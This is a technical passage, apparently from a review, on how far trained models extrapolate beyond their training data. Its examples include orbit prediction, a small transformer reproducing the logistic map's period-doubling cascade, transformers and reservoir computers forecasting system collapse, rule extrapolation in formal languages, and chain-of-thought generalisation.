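Here *x* and *y* give the planet's position relative to the star, *v* is its velocity, and μ is a mass calculated from the two bodies' masses. The model did not use the side task's output when it generated orbits. Angular momentum stays constant along an orbit, which is equivalent to Kepler's rule of equal areas. The rule holds for any force directed at the star, however the force varies with distance, so this training does not teach the model the inverse-square law.

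The models received 32 positions and generated the next 128. Over three training runs, adding a side task on angular momentum reduced the mean squared position error from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU, but much of that gain came from one run without the side task that had a very large error. When Christou and colleagues extended the comparison to five runs, the side task helped in every one, but the median error fell only from 0.18 to 0.13. They also tried a side task with a quantity that is not conserved, and angular momentum gave a lower error in only three of the five runs. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that learning a conserved quantity caused the improvement.

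They then fine-tuned the models on 25 force vectors per orbit for the planets of our solar system. Without further training, they tested the models on other points of those orbits and on changed orbits. The table gives the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 when the directions agree. The last model predicts movement relative to the star and has an extra training objective about how its internal values change between frames.

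| Model | Original orbits | Eccentricity 0.45 | Star twice as heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| With angular momentum | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Relative positions, extra objective | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

An eccentricity of 0.45 is inside the pretraining range. Both the original star and the heavier one are outside it, because the stars in pretraining had at most about a hundredth of the Sun's mass and the original star has about a hundred times that maximum. The last column therefore does not compare performance inside the range with performance outside it. The direction of the force also does not depend on the star's mass. A rule that always pointed from the planet to the star would score 1 in every column, and the models received both positions. Their main difficulty was learning that rule from the few labelled forces. Each row comes from a single pretrained model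 and the scores varied widely between orbits, so the small differences mean little.

Forecasts give more direct evidence. The model with relative positions but no extra objective had a squared error over 64 steps of 0.26 on reference orbits, 0.78 at an eccentricity of 0.45 and 1.63 at 0.75. All of these eccentricities are inside the training range, but only about 1% of the training orbits had an eccentricity above 0.75. A model can therefore do much worse where training examples are rare, even within the training range, although very elongated orbits are also harder to forecast because the planet moves fast near its star.

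In another set of tests, the error was 120 square AU for systems with heavier stars and 119 for new nominal systems without that shift. The large error therefore can't be attributed to the heavier stars, and it isn't evidence of a failure to extrapolate to them.

The model failed more clearly when the researchers added a second planet. Every training system had only one. The added planet exerted no force, so the original planet's true path stayed the same, but the model's error for the original planet rose from 0.66 to 5.04, about as bad as assuming that it stood still. The researchers avoided this by running the model on each planet separately, which uses their knowledge that the planets do not interact.

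### From "no force law" to "cannot extrapolate"

Failing to find a force law in a model does not show that the model can't handle unfamiliar orbits. To conclude that, we would have to assume that the tests would have found a force law if the model had one, and that only a force law carries over to new orbits. Internò and colleagues give good reason to doubt the first assumption. The second is false even for exact versions of the two methods, as a few cases show. In the table, Newton's method uses two positions and a fixed value for the star's mass, as the short-context model had to.

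| New case | Ellipse fitted to the history | Force from the last two positions |
|---|---|---|
| More elongated orbit | Works | Works |
| Star twice as heavy | Works | Fails |
| Comet on a hyperbola | Fails | Works |
| Second star at a known position | Fails | Works once its force is added |

The heavier star makes the planet move faster along the same kind of ellipse. The curve fitter can adjust to the faster motion because it appears in the history, but a rule that uses a fixed mass predicts a path that bends half as much as it should. A Newtonian model that inferred the mass from a third position would also handle this case. The force law has an advantage when the path is no longer an ellipse or when several forces act.

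A trained network only approximates these methods, and usually only over the values in its training data. On an orbit of size 1 with an eccentricity of 0.85, just above the range that Liu and colleagues used, the planet's distance from the star varies between 0.15 and 1.85. These distances all fall within the training range of 0.1 to 3.6, so a network that computes the force from the position would only need to handle distances in that range. A network that computes the eccentricity would need a value that it never produced in training. A circular orbit of radius 5 is outside the range of training distances for both networks. The Newtonian network would have to extend the inverse-square curve, and a network can fail at that as easily as one failed to extend Kepler's third law to distant exoplanets.

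Some evidence suggests that fitting the history can help with unfamiliar motion. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) describes a transformer trained on one dynamical system that then forecast another from a long stretch of that second system's past. It did better than simple baselines such as always predicting the average, though these are easy to beat.

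One could compare Liu and colleagues' two networks directly by training both on the same orbits, then testing them with the eccentricity, the orbit's size and the star's mass varied separately. Each test would have the networks predict first from real positions and then from their own predictions. If the networks use the methods that their internal values suggest, the short-context one should do better on slightly more elongated orbits and the long-context one on heavier stars.

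## Chaotic behaviour predicted from training on stable behaviour

The planet still travelled around an ellipse when researchers changed its orbit's shape or its star's mass. In other systems, a small change in one number can replace one kind of behaviour with another. For example, a population that had settled at a fixed size can start to swing up and down, or the voltage in a power grid can collapse. A model trained only on one side of such a change has to predict behaviour absent from its training data. In 2026, a very small transformer did this for several textbook systems, while much larger ones failed a similar test.

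### From a steady population to chaos

The *logistic map* is a simple model of how a population changes from one year to the next:

$$x(t+1)=r\,x(t)\,[1-x(t)]$$

Here *x* is the population as a fraction of its maximum, and the control parameter *r* sets how fast it grows. The factor 1 − *x* represents crowding. At *r* = 2.5, a population of 0.5 becomes 0.625, then 0.586, 0.607 and 0.597, and settles at 0.6. At *r* = 3.2, the population eventually alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799.

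A population of 1 − 1/*r* reproduces itself exactly, on both sides of this change. What differs is whether nearby populations move towards it. Each year, a small deviation from the steady value is multiplied by the slope of the curve at that point:

$$r(1-2x)=2-r\qquad\text{at}\quad x=1-\frac1r$$

At *r* = 2.5 the slope is −0.5, so the deviation changes sign and halves each year. At *r* = 3.2 the slope is −1.2, so the deviation grows by a fifth each year until the population swings between two values. The behaviour changes at *r* = 3, where the slope is −1.

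As *r* increases, the two-year cycle becomes unstable in the same way. A four-year cycle replaces it at about *r* = 3.449, followed by an eight-year cycle at 3.544 and a sixteen-year cycle at 3.564. Each step is a *period doubling*. The gaps between them shrink quickly, and the ratio of each gap to the next approaches 4.6692, the *Feigenbaum constant*. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit below *r* ≈ 3.57. Above that value the behaviour is mostly *chaotic*, which means the population never repeats itself and tiny differences grow. At *r* = 3.8 they grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year on average, so an error of 0.0001 reaches 0.1 in about 16 years.

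For other curves with a single hump, such as *r* sin(π*x*), the doublings occur at different values of *r*, but the ratio still approaches 4.6692 as long as the top of the hump is rounded like a parabola.

### A transformer trained on populations that settle

*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) describes a transformer with 8,304 parameters, trained on the logistic map with *r* between 2 and 3, where populations settle at a fixed size. Each training sequence gave *r* and a random starting population, followed by an average of between five and six steps. In the test, the model received values of *r* up to 4 and generated long sequences in a closed loop, with only *r* and its latest prediction as input. The table gives the values of *r* at which the period of the model's cycles doubled.

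| Change of period | True map | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 3.0000 | 2.9692 |
| 2 to 4 | 3.4495 | 3.3927 |
| 4 to 8 | 3.5441 | 3.4849 |
| 8 to 16 | 3.5644 | 3.5049 |
| 64 to 128 | 3.5699 | 3.5103 |

The researchers confirmed seven doublings in a row, up to a period of 128. The ratio of the last two gaps was 4.6687, compared with 4.6691 for the true map at the same stage. The model's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is too coarse to resolve the two longest periods, which occupy very narrow ranges of *r*, so this confirmation needed higher precision.

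The model predicted the positions of the doublings less accurately than the ratio. It placed every doubling at a value of *r* that was 0.03 to 0.06 too low, so by *r* = 3.55, where the true map repeats every eight years, it had already passed all seven doublings. At *r* = 3.9, where the true map is chaotic, the model settled into a three-year cycle. In a second training run, the doublings were up to 0.036 too high, and in a third they were up to 0.020 too low.

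The model did not need training examples close to the change. When the researchers trained it only on *r* between 2 and 2.5, its first doubling came at *r* = 2.93. Across four training ranges, with three runs for each, a cascade of doublings appeared in 11 of the 12 runs.

The researchers ran two controls to test whether the model used *r*. In one, they shuffled the values of *r* among the training sequences, so that the populations were still correct but the labels were not. No doublings appeared in any of three runs. They also calculated how far, on average, the generated populations would have to be moved to match the true distribution. Outside the training range, this distance was 0.19 with shuffled labels and 0.028 with correct ones.

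In the other control, they blocked attention from the populations to *r* in a trained model. In the run shown in the table, blocking it in the second layer raised the distance from 0.035 to 0.606 and removed the doublings. The layer that mattered differed between runs, and in some runs one or two doublings remained. Both controls show that the cascade depends on what the model learned about *r*, not just on feeding a network its own output.

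### Why the jump to chaos is smaller than it looks

*Position* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, argues that predicting behaviour beyond such a change is much harder than handling an ordinary distribution shift, because the kind of behaviour changes. For the logistic map, however, only the long-run behaviour changes in kind. The rule linking one year to the next has the same form at *r* = 3.2 as at *r* = 2.8, with a slightly taller curve.

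The training data covered almost the whole of that curve, so *r* was the only input that left its training range in the test. Starting populations were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.99, and the sequences were so short that much of the data came from before the population had settled. Training only on settled populations would have covered just one point of the curve for each value of *r*.

The model also received *r* directly, whereas the orbit models had to infer a star's mass from the planet's motion. The rule is also linear in *r*. A population of 0.5 becomes 0.5 at *r* = 2 and 0.75 at *r* = 3. A straight line through these points correctly gives 0.875 at *r* = 3.5, and the same holds for every other population. The training data don't rule out a relation that curves outside the training range, but a learner biased towards straight lines will extend this one well.

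The transformer's building blocks suit the task too. They use the function *s*(*z*) = *z*σ(*z*), where σ gives values between 0 and 1 and σ(*z*) + σ(−*z*) = 1. It follows that

$$s(a)\,b-s(-a)\,b=ab$$

so two such units can multiply two numbers exactly. The network could therefore learn the curve *x*(1 − *x*) and multiply it by *r*, though the researchers do not claim that it works this way inside.

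Much simpler methods did at least as well, so the success owes little to the transformer's design. The logistic map is *rx* − *rx*², which a cubic polynomial in *r* and *x* can represent exactly. The researchers fitted such a polynomial to the same kind of data, and its distance from the true distribution was 0.002, about the same as between two samples from the true map. The transformer's distance was 0.028. An ordinary network without attention, of about the same size, reached 0.023 and also produced seven doublings, with a ratio of 4.6683.

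The ratio is weak evidence that a model has found the law, because every hump with a parabola-like top gives the same ratio. The researchers checked this with the curve 1 − μ|*x*|⁴, whose flatter top gives a ratio of about 7.28. They trained the same transformer on values of μ below the first doubling. It produced one doubling, at μ = 0.499 instead of 0.488, and they could confirm no others. The top of its learned curve was shaped like a parabola. So the network seems to have a bias towards parabola-like tops, which happened to be right for the logistic map. Since μ also enters the rule linearly, this failure shows that a linear parameter is not enough for success.

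### A better next step and a worse long run

The researchers followed one model through its 20,000 training updates. Between updates 6,000 and 10,000, its mean squared error in one-step prediction outside the training range fell from 0.00110 to 0.00024. Over the same period, the distance between its closed-loop populations and the true distribution rose from 0.030 to 0.087, before falling to 0.035 by the end of training.

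One-step error is an average over all populations, but a model running in the closed loop reaches only some of them, and its behaviour there depends on the slope of its curve as well as the height. Suppose a model's curve is wrong by 0.001 × sin(100*x*). Its predictions are off by at most 0.001, but its slope can be off by 0.1. Since the slope at the steady population is 2 − *r*, this could move the first doubling from *r* = 3 to about 3.1.

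Testing a model on real prefixes is still the way to find out whether it has learned the next-step rule, but a low error there does not guarantee the right long-run behaviour. Testing that requires comparing the distribution of values, the periods and the points at which the periods change. A year-by-year comparison with the truth does not work for chaotic forecasts, since even an excellent model will be far off after a few dozen steps. Counting period doublings alone is too lenient, because some models with blocked attention kept two doublings although their distributions had changed greatly.

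The same results make it harder to decide when to stop training. Picking the update with the best closed-loop behaviour at unseen values of *r* would use the test data to select the model, and selecting by one-step error would have meant choosing update 10,000 over update 6,000.

### Convection and hidden cycles

The researchers then turned to systems that change continuously. The first was Edward Lorenz's model of convection, in which three quantities follow

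$$\frac{du}{dt}=\sigma v-\sigma u,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=\rho u-uw-v,\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=uv-\frac{8w}{3}$$

The system settles at a fixed point for some values of ρ and σ. For others, it circles one of two points and switches irregularly between them, tracing the system's two well-known "wings". A larger transformer, with about 526,000 parameters, learned from the first five time units of 2,048 trajectories, all at values of ρ and σ where the system eventually settles.

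The model correctly predicted whether the system settles for 593 of 625 pairs of ρ and σ values on a grid. The true system never settles and switches repeatedly for 375 of the 625 pairs, and the model reproduced the switching for 362 of them, although no training example ended in lasting motion. At the usual values of ρ = 28 and σ = 10, nearby trajectories generated by the model separated at a rate of 1.04 per time unit, compared with 0.90 in the true system, so the generated motion was chaotic rather than just irregular.

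The researchers chose this grid and this version of the model after seeing results over a wider range, and they describe the outcome as an illustration that such extrapolation can happen. On the wider grid, with ρ up to 409, the model found only 9 of the 358 cases with the simplest type of repeating cycle.

The training region also mattered. In a separate experiment with σ fixed at 10, models trained on ρ below 13.9 produced sustained switching in none of eight tests, while a model trained on ρ between 13.9 and 24.1 produced it in all eight. In this higher range, the system can wander chaotically between the wings for a long time before it settles, so the training sequences could contain stretches of the motion that the model later had to sustain.

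The second system was a *generalised Hopf* system, a point moving around the origin at a constant rate while its distance *R* changes:

$$\dot R=R\,(\mu_1+\mu_2R^2-R^4)$$

In training, every trajectory spiralled in to the origin. With μ₁ = −0.1 and μ₂ = 1, a point that starts within about 0.34 of the origin should still spiral in, but one that starts farther out should approach a circle of radius 0.942. The model reproduced both outcomes, with a radius of 0.948 for the circle. It predicted the correct outcome in all 36 runs, which covered nine pairs of values, two of them from the training region. Closer tests found errors near the boundaries. The origin should become unstable at μ₁ = 0 whatever the value of μ₂, but in the model this happened at values of μ₁ ranging from −0.056 to 0.007.

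In both systems, as in the logistic map, the control parameters enter the equations linearly. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) point out in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that this is common in physics, where a parameter usually acts on only one or a few terms. In networks, it often influences nearly every term. Small mistaken influences do no harm inside the training range, but outside it they grow in proportion to the parameter.

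Trede and colleagues trained two kinds of network on the Lorenz system at values of ρ where the system settles. One was ordinary, and the other had a penalty that favoured few, simple influences. Both were about equally accurate in that range. At higher values, the ordinary network failed at the transition to chaos, near ρ = 24.7, while the penalised one kept predicting correctly far past the transition. The networks did not receive ρ. They learned a hidden number for each training system, and the researchers extended the trend in those numbers to new values of ρ. This is harder than the transformer's task, which may be why the ordinary network failed.

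Predicting in steps can also make a linear relation nonlinear. If *x* shrinks at the rate *px*, a step of length Δ*t* multiplies it by *e*^(−*p*Δ*t*), which is close to the linear expression 1 − *p*Δ*t* only when the step is short. The Lorenz transformer used steps of 0.01, so the relation it had to extend was almost linear. Longer steps would have made the same physical law harder to extend.

### Collapses that transformers missed

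Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, tested the opposite change, from lasting fluctuations to collapse. One of their systems is a food chain of a resource, its consumers and their predators. A parameter *K* sets how much of the resource the environment can support. Below *K* = 0.99976, the three populations fluctuate chaotically forever. Above it, they fluctuate for a while before the predators die out. The models received *K* as an input and were trained at *K* = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, then had to predict the populations at higher values.

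The researchers compared transformers with *reservoir computers*, which are recurrent networks whose internal connections stay random. The network's state **s** changes by

$$\mathbf s(t+\Delta t)=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf s(t)+\alpha\tanh\!\big(W\mathbf s(t)+W_{\text{in}}\mathbf x(t)+W_p(p+p_0)\big)$$

where **x** is the state of the system to predict, *p* is its control parameter and α sets how fast the network reacts. Training leaves all the *W* matrices alone and fits only a linear formula that reads the next **x** from **s**, by ridge regression. This takes a second or two, compared with well over an hour for the transformers. In the tests it runs in the closed loop, so it is autoregressive too.

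For each system, Zhai and colleagues raised the parameter step by step and recorded whether a model predicted the change, and at what value. The table includes a power grid, a laser cavity and a model of flame fronts in which chaos gives way to a regular wave.

| System | True critical value | Transformer runs with the change | Average value | Reservoir runs with the change | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
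| Food chain | 0.99976 | 38% | 1.150 | 100% | 0.99986 |
| Power grid | 2.98983 | 0.1% | 3.026 | 100% | 2.98983 |
| Laser cavity | 1.0027 | 0% | none | 100% | 1.0073 |
| Flame fronts | 200.04 | 30% | 200.33 | 94% | 200.16 |

The 38% for the food chain overstates the transformer's success. The collapses it predicted occurred on average at *K* = 1.15, which exceeds the highest training value by eight times the width of the training range. Just above the true critical value, the transformers' predictions kept fluctuating as they had in training. The transformers had forecast the training systems well for 250 steps, so they had not simply failed to learn. Training on 21 to 31 parameter values instead of three did not help, nor did using smaller or larger networks.

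Zhai and colleagues suggest that a reservoir computer has an advantage because it is itself a system evolving in time, and its evolution shifts smoothly with the parameter, whereas a transformer only maps a window of past values to the next one. They call this explanation heuristic, and the logistic-map results are evidence against part of it. The transformer in that experiment produced chaos even though it mapped *r* and a single population to the next population, with no internal state carried along.

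Another possible explanation is the training data. The logistic transformer learned from populations of almost every size. The food-chain models learned only from states that occur during the lasting fluctuations, but a collapsing food chain also passes through other states. These missing states can't be the whole explanation, though, because the reservoir computers succeeded without training on them.

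The length of the history may matter more. Zhai and colleagues' transformers could use up to 512 past points, enough to continue a familiar fluctuation without relying much on *K*. The logistic transformer had to use its label because *r* can't be inferred from a single population value. In a reservoir computer, the random weights that bring in the parameter are fixed, so training can't remove the parameter's influence. The researchers also tuned the strength of that influence separately for each system, while the transformer had one set of hyperparameters for the first three. Shortening the transformer's window would test whether the history length matters, but neither study reports doing this on the collapsing systems.

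### Forecasting an unfamiliar system from its own past

Some forecasting models receive no control parameter and must infer a system's behaviour from part of its past, such as the two-layer transformer in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*. Its test system obeyed different equations from its training system, so the relation changed, as it did with the plucked string. The model can succeed only by inferring the new law from the context instead of applying the training system's law.

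The model appears to use a kind of lookup, comparing the latest few values with earlier stretches of the context and predicting what tended to follow similar ones. Several successive values can replace quantities that the model does not observe, just as two positions of a planet can be used to estimate its velocity. When the new system had more hidden variables, the model based its predictions on longer stretches, as the theory of reconstructing a system from successive values requires.

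Forecast error still depended on the training system. Across 500 pairs of systems, it tended to be larger the more the new system's step-to-step behaviour differed from the training system's, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Early in training, forecasts of unfamiliar systems began to get worse while those of the training system were still improving, but forecasts of the unfamiliar systems later improved again.

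In *Test-Time Forecasting*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) kept the equations the same but moved the control parameters outside the training range, so their models had to extend a learned relation. Before each forecast, a model fits a small internal predictor to the context by repeated correction. They trained the models to predict one step ahead on easier cases, then tested them on harder ones with closed-loop generation, where each prediction becomes input for the next. One model, with just 17 parameters, learned how a substance drifts and spreads in a moving fluid. The ratio of drift to spreading reached about 300,000 in training and 100 million in the test. With enough rounds of correction, the model's internal weights gave the right ratio. Its design helped because it splits the substance's distribution into waves, which this equation treats separately.

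Results were more mixed on less convenient systems. On a driven oscillator with chaotic motion, the model covered only one part of the motion with one round of correction, but all of it with 32. On the equation for flame fronts, more rounds reduced the error but gave the smallest ripples too much energy.

In all these tests, the context came from the new system, so the models had data on the behaviour they had to continue. But a context recorded before a collapse contains only fluctuations. Zhai and colleagues gave such a context from the food chain to Panda, a forecaster pretrained on more than 20,000 simulated chaotic systems. Panda followed the populations for several cycles but did not reliably predict the collapse. It also failed to reproduce the long-run pattern below the critical value, so its failure was not specific to collapse.

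Warning that a transition is near is easier than forecasting what comes after it. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) describes TipPFN, a model trained on simulated examples of three standard kinds of transition. It remained competitive with other warning methods on transitions caused by conditions changing too fast, a mechanism absent from its training data. TipPFN can warn of a transition without having learned the system's law, because it only has to detect the signs that precede it.

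## Rules in symbol strings and chains of reasoning

In the physical systems, the quantity outside its training range was usually a measurement or a control parameter, such as a speed or a growth rate. For strings of symbols, it is usually length. *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension* (Fujisawa and Kanai, 2022), for example, counts a sum as extrapolation if its numbers have more digits than those in training. A string of ordinary length can also be unfamiliar if it breaks a rule that every training string obeyed. A chain of reasoning can be longer than any in training even when each step is familiar.

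### A prompt that breaks one of two rules

The strings *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on follow two rules: every *a* comes before every *b*, and there are equally many of each. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, trained networks on such strings and then gave them prompts like *bbaab*. No completion of this prompt can satisfy the first rule, but adding one *a* satisfies the second. They call it *rule extrapolation* when a network's completion follows the rule that can still be satisfied.

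All lengths in this test were within the training range, since the prompts had eight letters and the training strings had up to 256. But the training strings don't determine the right completion. They fit both a rule that the string must have equally many of each letter and a rule that the last *a* must be followed by as many *b*'s as there are *a*'s. For *bbaab*, the first rule adds an *a* and the second adds a *b*. A network that fails this test may therefore still have learned the training language perfectly. The raised sine wave had the same problem.

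The researchers compared several architectures on six languages, each defined by two rules. The table gives the percentage of completions that kept the unbroken rule, averaged over five training runs. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is an older recurrent network, and Mamba is the recurrent model that had trouble with long sums. The chance level is the score from choosing every symbol at random.

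| Training strings | Rule to keep | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A *b*, then any mixture with an even number of *a*'s | Even number of *a*'s | 50% | 86% | 59% | 45% |
| *b*'s, then an even number of *a*'s | Even number of *a*'s | 50% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| *a*'s, then equally many *b*'s | Equal numbers | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% |
| *a*'s, *b*'s, then *c*'s, equally many of each | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
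| Nested brackets and parentheses | Brackets match and nest | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% |
| Paired brackets and parentheses, nested or not | Brackets match | 13% | 100% | 68% | 98% |

Chance is too low a baseline for the *a*'s and *b*'s. About 27% of the test prompts already contain equal numbers of each letter, so a network that stops immediately scores about 27%. Mamba scored barely higher, and the LSTM's score varied widely between runs. The transformer clearly did better, although its training did not reward it for treating the two rules separately.

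The transformer did worst on the first two languages, which are *regular*, meaning a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise them. To check for an even number of *a*'s, a recurrent network only has to flip one stored bit at each *a*. Attention produces averages, which suit this task badly. In a string of 100 letters, 50 and 51 *a*'s give averages of 0.50 and 0.51 but require opposite answers. Larger transformers did not do meaningfully better.

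The transformer also did badly on prompts that obeyed both rules, so this was not mainly a failure to extrapolate. On the second language, it kept the number of *a*'s even for 16% of these prompts and put the *b*'s first for only 18%, while the LSTM did both every time. Putting the *b*'s first requires no counting, so difficulty with even numbers can't be the whole explanation. The transformer's one-step loss was nearly as low as the LSTM's, so, as with the logistic map, good one-step prediction did not guarantee good closed-loop generation.

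The ranking also depended on how the networks generated their completions. For the results in the table, they always chose the most probable symbol. When they drew symbols at random according to their probabilities, the LSTM seemed to do best.

### Which completion is the right one

Mészáros and colleagues also ask what an ideal learner would do with a prompt that could never occur in its training data. Their answer adapts a theory by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical study of induction. The learner considers every computable rule *pᵢ* for predicting the next symbol and weights the rules by simplicity and fit:

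$$p(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1},D)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}),\qquad w_i\propto 2^{-K_i}\,p_i(D)$$

Here *D* is the training data, *pᵢ*(*D*) is the probability of that data under rule *i*, and *Kᵢ* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule. If two rules fit the training data equally well, and one has a program five bits shorter, that rule gets 32 times the weight. Adding training strings doesn't change this ratio as long as both rules fit them equally well, so the inductive bias still matters with unlimited data.

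No program can compute *K* for every rule, and the value of *K* depends on the programming language, so the theory doesn't settle whether *bbaab* should continue with an *a*. But it does fit the observation that a transformer first learned to make all strings with the *a*'s first more likely, and only later in training singled out those with equal numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s. The rule about order is arguably simpler than the rule about equal numbers.

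### How written steps make a problem familiar

Language models often write intermediate steps before they answer, called a *chain of thought*. Suppose a problem asks for several operations on a string, such as reversing it and then moving its first symbol to the end. With five kinds of operation, there are 125 possible sequences of three and almost two million of nine. A model that answers at once has to work out the combined effect of an unfamiliar sequence. If it instead writes the string down after each operation, going from *ABC* to *CBA* to *BAC*, it only has to apply one familiar operation at a time.

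Liang, Yuan and Zhou (November 2026) tested this idea in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They further trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model, on strings of six symbols with five operations. The table gives its accuracy on problems with different numbers of operations.

| Operations in training problems | Steps written out | 3 operations | 5 | 7 | 9 |
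|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 1 | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 | Yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |

Written steps also helped with new combinations of operations. When "duplicate" appeared in training only in single-operation problems, the model solved 66.7% of nine-operation problems with written steps and 3.4% without them.

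Each written step has to contain everything the next one needs. Average accuracy on seven operations fell from 85.4% to 67.6% when the steps left out the current string and the remaining operations, so that the model had to find them further back.

### How errors add up along a chain

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of the final answer. Suppose a problem takes *T* steps of *k* tokens each. If *Rᵢ* is the model's average loss per token at step *i*, when all earlier steps are correct, then

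$$R_{\text{final}}\le\frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_i$$

where *B* is the largest loss the researchers allow for one token. If the model always writes its most probable token and that token is wrong, the correct one had a probability of at most one half, so its loss was at least log 2. Averaged over the step, this is at least (log 2)/*k*. A step with a low average loss can therefore contain an error only rarely. Adding up these chances over all the steps limits how often the chain goes wrong, and a wrong chain costs at most *B*.

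The final loss cannot exceed *B* anyway, so the limit is useful only if the step losses add up to less than (log 2)/*k*. For nine steps of 20 tokens, the average loss must be below 0.0039, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.6% for each correct token.

The result assumes that each step, taken alone, comes from the same distribution as the training steps, so only the sequence of steps may be new. If the steps differ from those in training, the limit gains an extra term for each step, equal to the largest difference between training and test loss across all models of the type considered. This difference can't be measured from training data alone. The theorem explains how a model can combine steps it has already learned, but not how it could extend a single step to unseen conditions.

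The assumption seems to fail partly even in the researchers' own experiment. The model trained on three operations solved 99.3% of three-operation problems, which implies an accuracy of about 99.8% per step. At that rate it would have solved 98% of the nine-operation problems, but it solved 79%. A likely reason is that each written step lists the operations still to come, so a nine-operation problem starts with a longer list than any in training. Repeated duplication can also make the strings unusually long.

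With *n* training examples for each of *T* steps, the part of the error bound due to limited data grows as √(*T*/*n*). It grows more slowly than *T* because the same model handles every step and learns from all the examples.

### Learning the step from rewards

The model in this experiment trained on correct intermediate steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, January 2026) shows that a transformer can learn to produce such steps without being shown them, through *reinforcement learning*, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Each problem listed the links of two separate chains in shuffled order and gave a starting point. The model had to name the end of the chain containing that point. With the links 3→8, 5→9, 7→3 and 9→2 and the starting point 7, the answer is 8.

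The model, a one-layer transformer, wrote one point after another until it reached the end of either chain. Its reward depended only on whether this was the right end. Each chain had 12 points, and every training problem started at most four steps from the end. The researchers then tested starting points up to 11 steps away, and the model solved every problem by following the links one at a time.

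The number of steps went beyond the training range, but the steps themselves hardly changed. At each one, the model has to find the link that starts at the current point. The chains had 12 points in both training and testing, and the transformer had no position codes that could run out, so the eleventh step looks much like the first. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with chains of 100 points.

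Ran-Milo and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified transformer in which training changes only the attention weights. The main conditions are that the model is already somewhat more likely to follow a link forwards than backwards before reinforcement learning, and that the training data contain enough problems that start close to the end of the chain. Training can then make each step as reliable as desired, in a time that grows with the square of the chain length. If every training problem requires at least a fixed fraction of the chain, the model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the chain length.

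A model learns so little from long problems because, before training, it often jumps to an unrelated point. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end. If it jumps at one step in ten, it completes a three-step problem without a jump 73% of the time, but a fifty-step problem only 0.5% of the time. The reward for the long problem is therefore almost random and provides hardly any information about which steps were good.

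The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on systems of equations with 15 variables, each 0 or 1. The hardest problems required following 14 dependencies in a row. After training only on these, the model solved 52.9% of new ones, little better than guessing. After training on a mixture of problems with at most nine dependencies, it solved 91.6% of the hardest problems. A mixture of only hard problems again gave 52.9%, so variety alone didn't explain the gain.

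Training on only very simple problems failed in this setting, so the four-step result does not carry over directly to language models. Qwen's pretraining data may have included longer chains of equations, so nine dependencies was the maximum in its reinforcement learning data but not necessarily in all its training data.

Writing out steps also gives the model more computation, which chain problems require. The researchers prove that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably solve chain problems of every size in a single step.

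### A known task plus a learned change

Written steps help when a problem divides into familiar operations. In May 2026, Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, proposed treating an unfamiliar task as a known task plus a familiar change. Netanyahu and colleagues had done this for single inputs, and here the method applies to whole functions:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x)\approx\Psi(x,\,f_{\text{known}},\,\varphi)$$

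The network Ψ learns from pairs of training tasks how a change φ turns one task into another. For example, if the training data contain cannon shots at speeds of 30 to 60, the network predicts a shot at 65 by taking the trajectory for 60 and applying a change of +5, which it learned from pairs such as 50 and 55.

From only a few examples of a new task, the method must find a suitable known task and the change that turns it into the new one. For continuous quantities, it places the tasks in a space where similar tasks lie close together, then subtracts the nearest known task from the new one to get the change. Otherwise, it tries many combinations of known task and change and keeps the one that best predicts the examples. The table compares the method with ordinary training and with a version that received the correct known task or the true parameters. The first three rows give squared errors,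 and the others give accuracy.

| Unfamiliar task | Ordinary training | Known task plus change | Correct information given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic curves, parameters out of range | 120,000 | 733 | 1,140 |
| Exponential curves, parameters out of range | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Polynomials of degree 9 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Parity of six hidden bits | 52.9% | 66.1% | 100% |
| New combinations of string functions | 19.8% | 45.3% | 76.0% |

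For the quadratic curves, an ordinary network that received the exact parameters still had an error of 118,000, so it failed to extend the relation even when it did not have to identify the task. The gain for exponential curves was much smaller.

In the parity test, a language model had to decide whether a hidden set of bits contained an odd number of ones. It was trained on sets of two to five bits and tested on sets of six. A known task gives the parity of five of the bits, and the sixth reverses the answer if it is 1. The model made no mistakes when it was told which known task to use, so it had learned how to extend a task by one bit. When it had to search for the known task, its accuracy fell to 66.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, because the search often picked the wrong one.

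The model scored 30.2% on the string functions when it wrote out its reasoning and a majority vote over 16 attempts decided the answer. The new method did better than this baseline, which is stronger than ordinary training.

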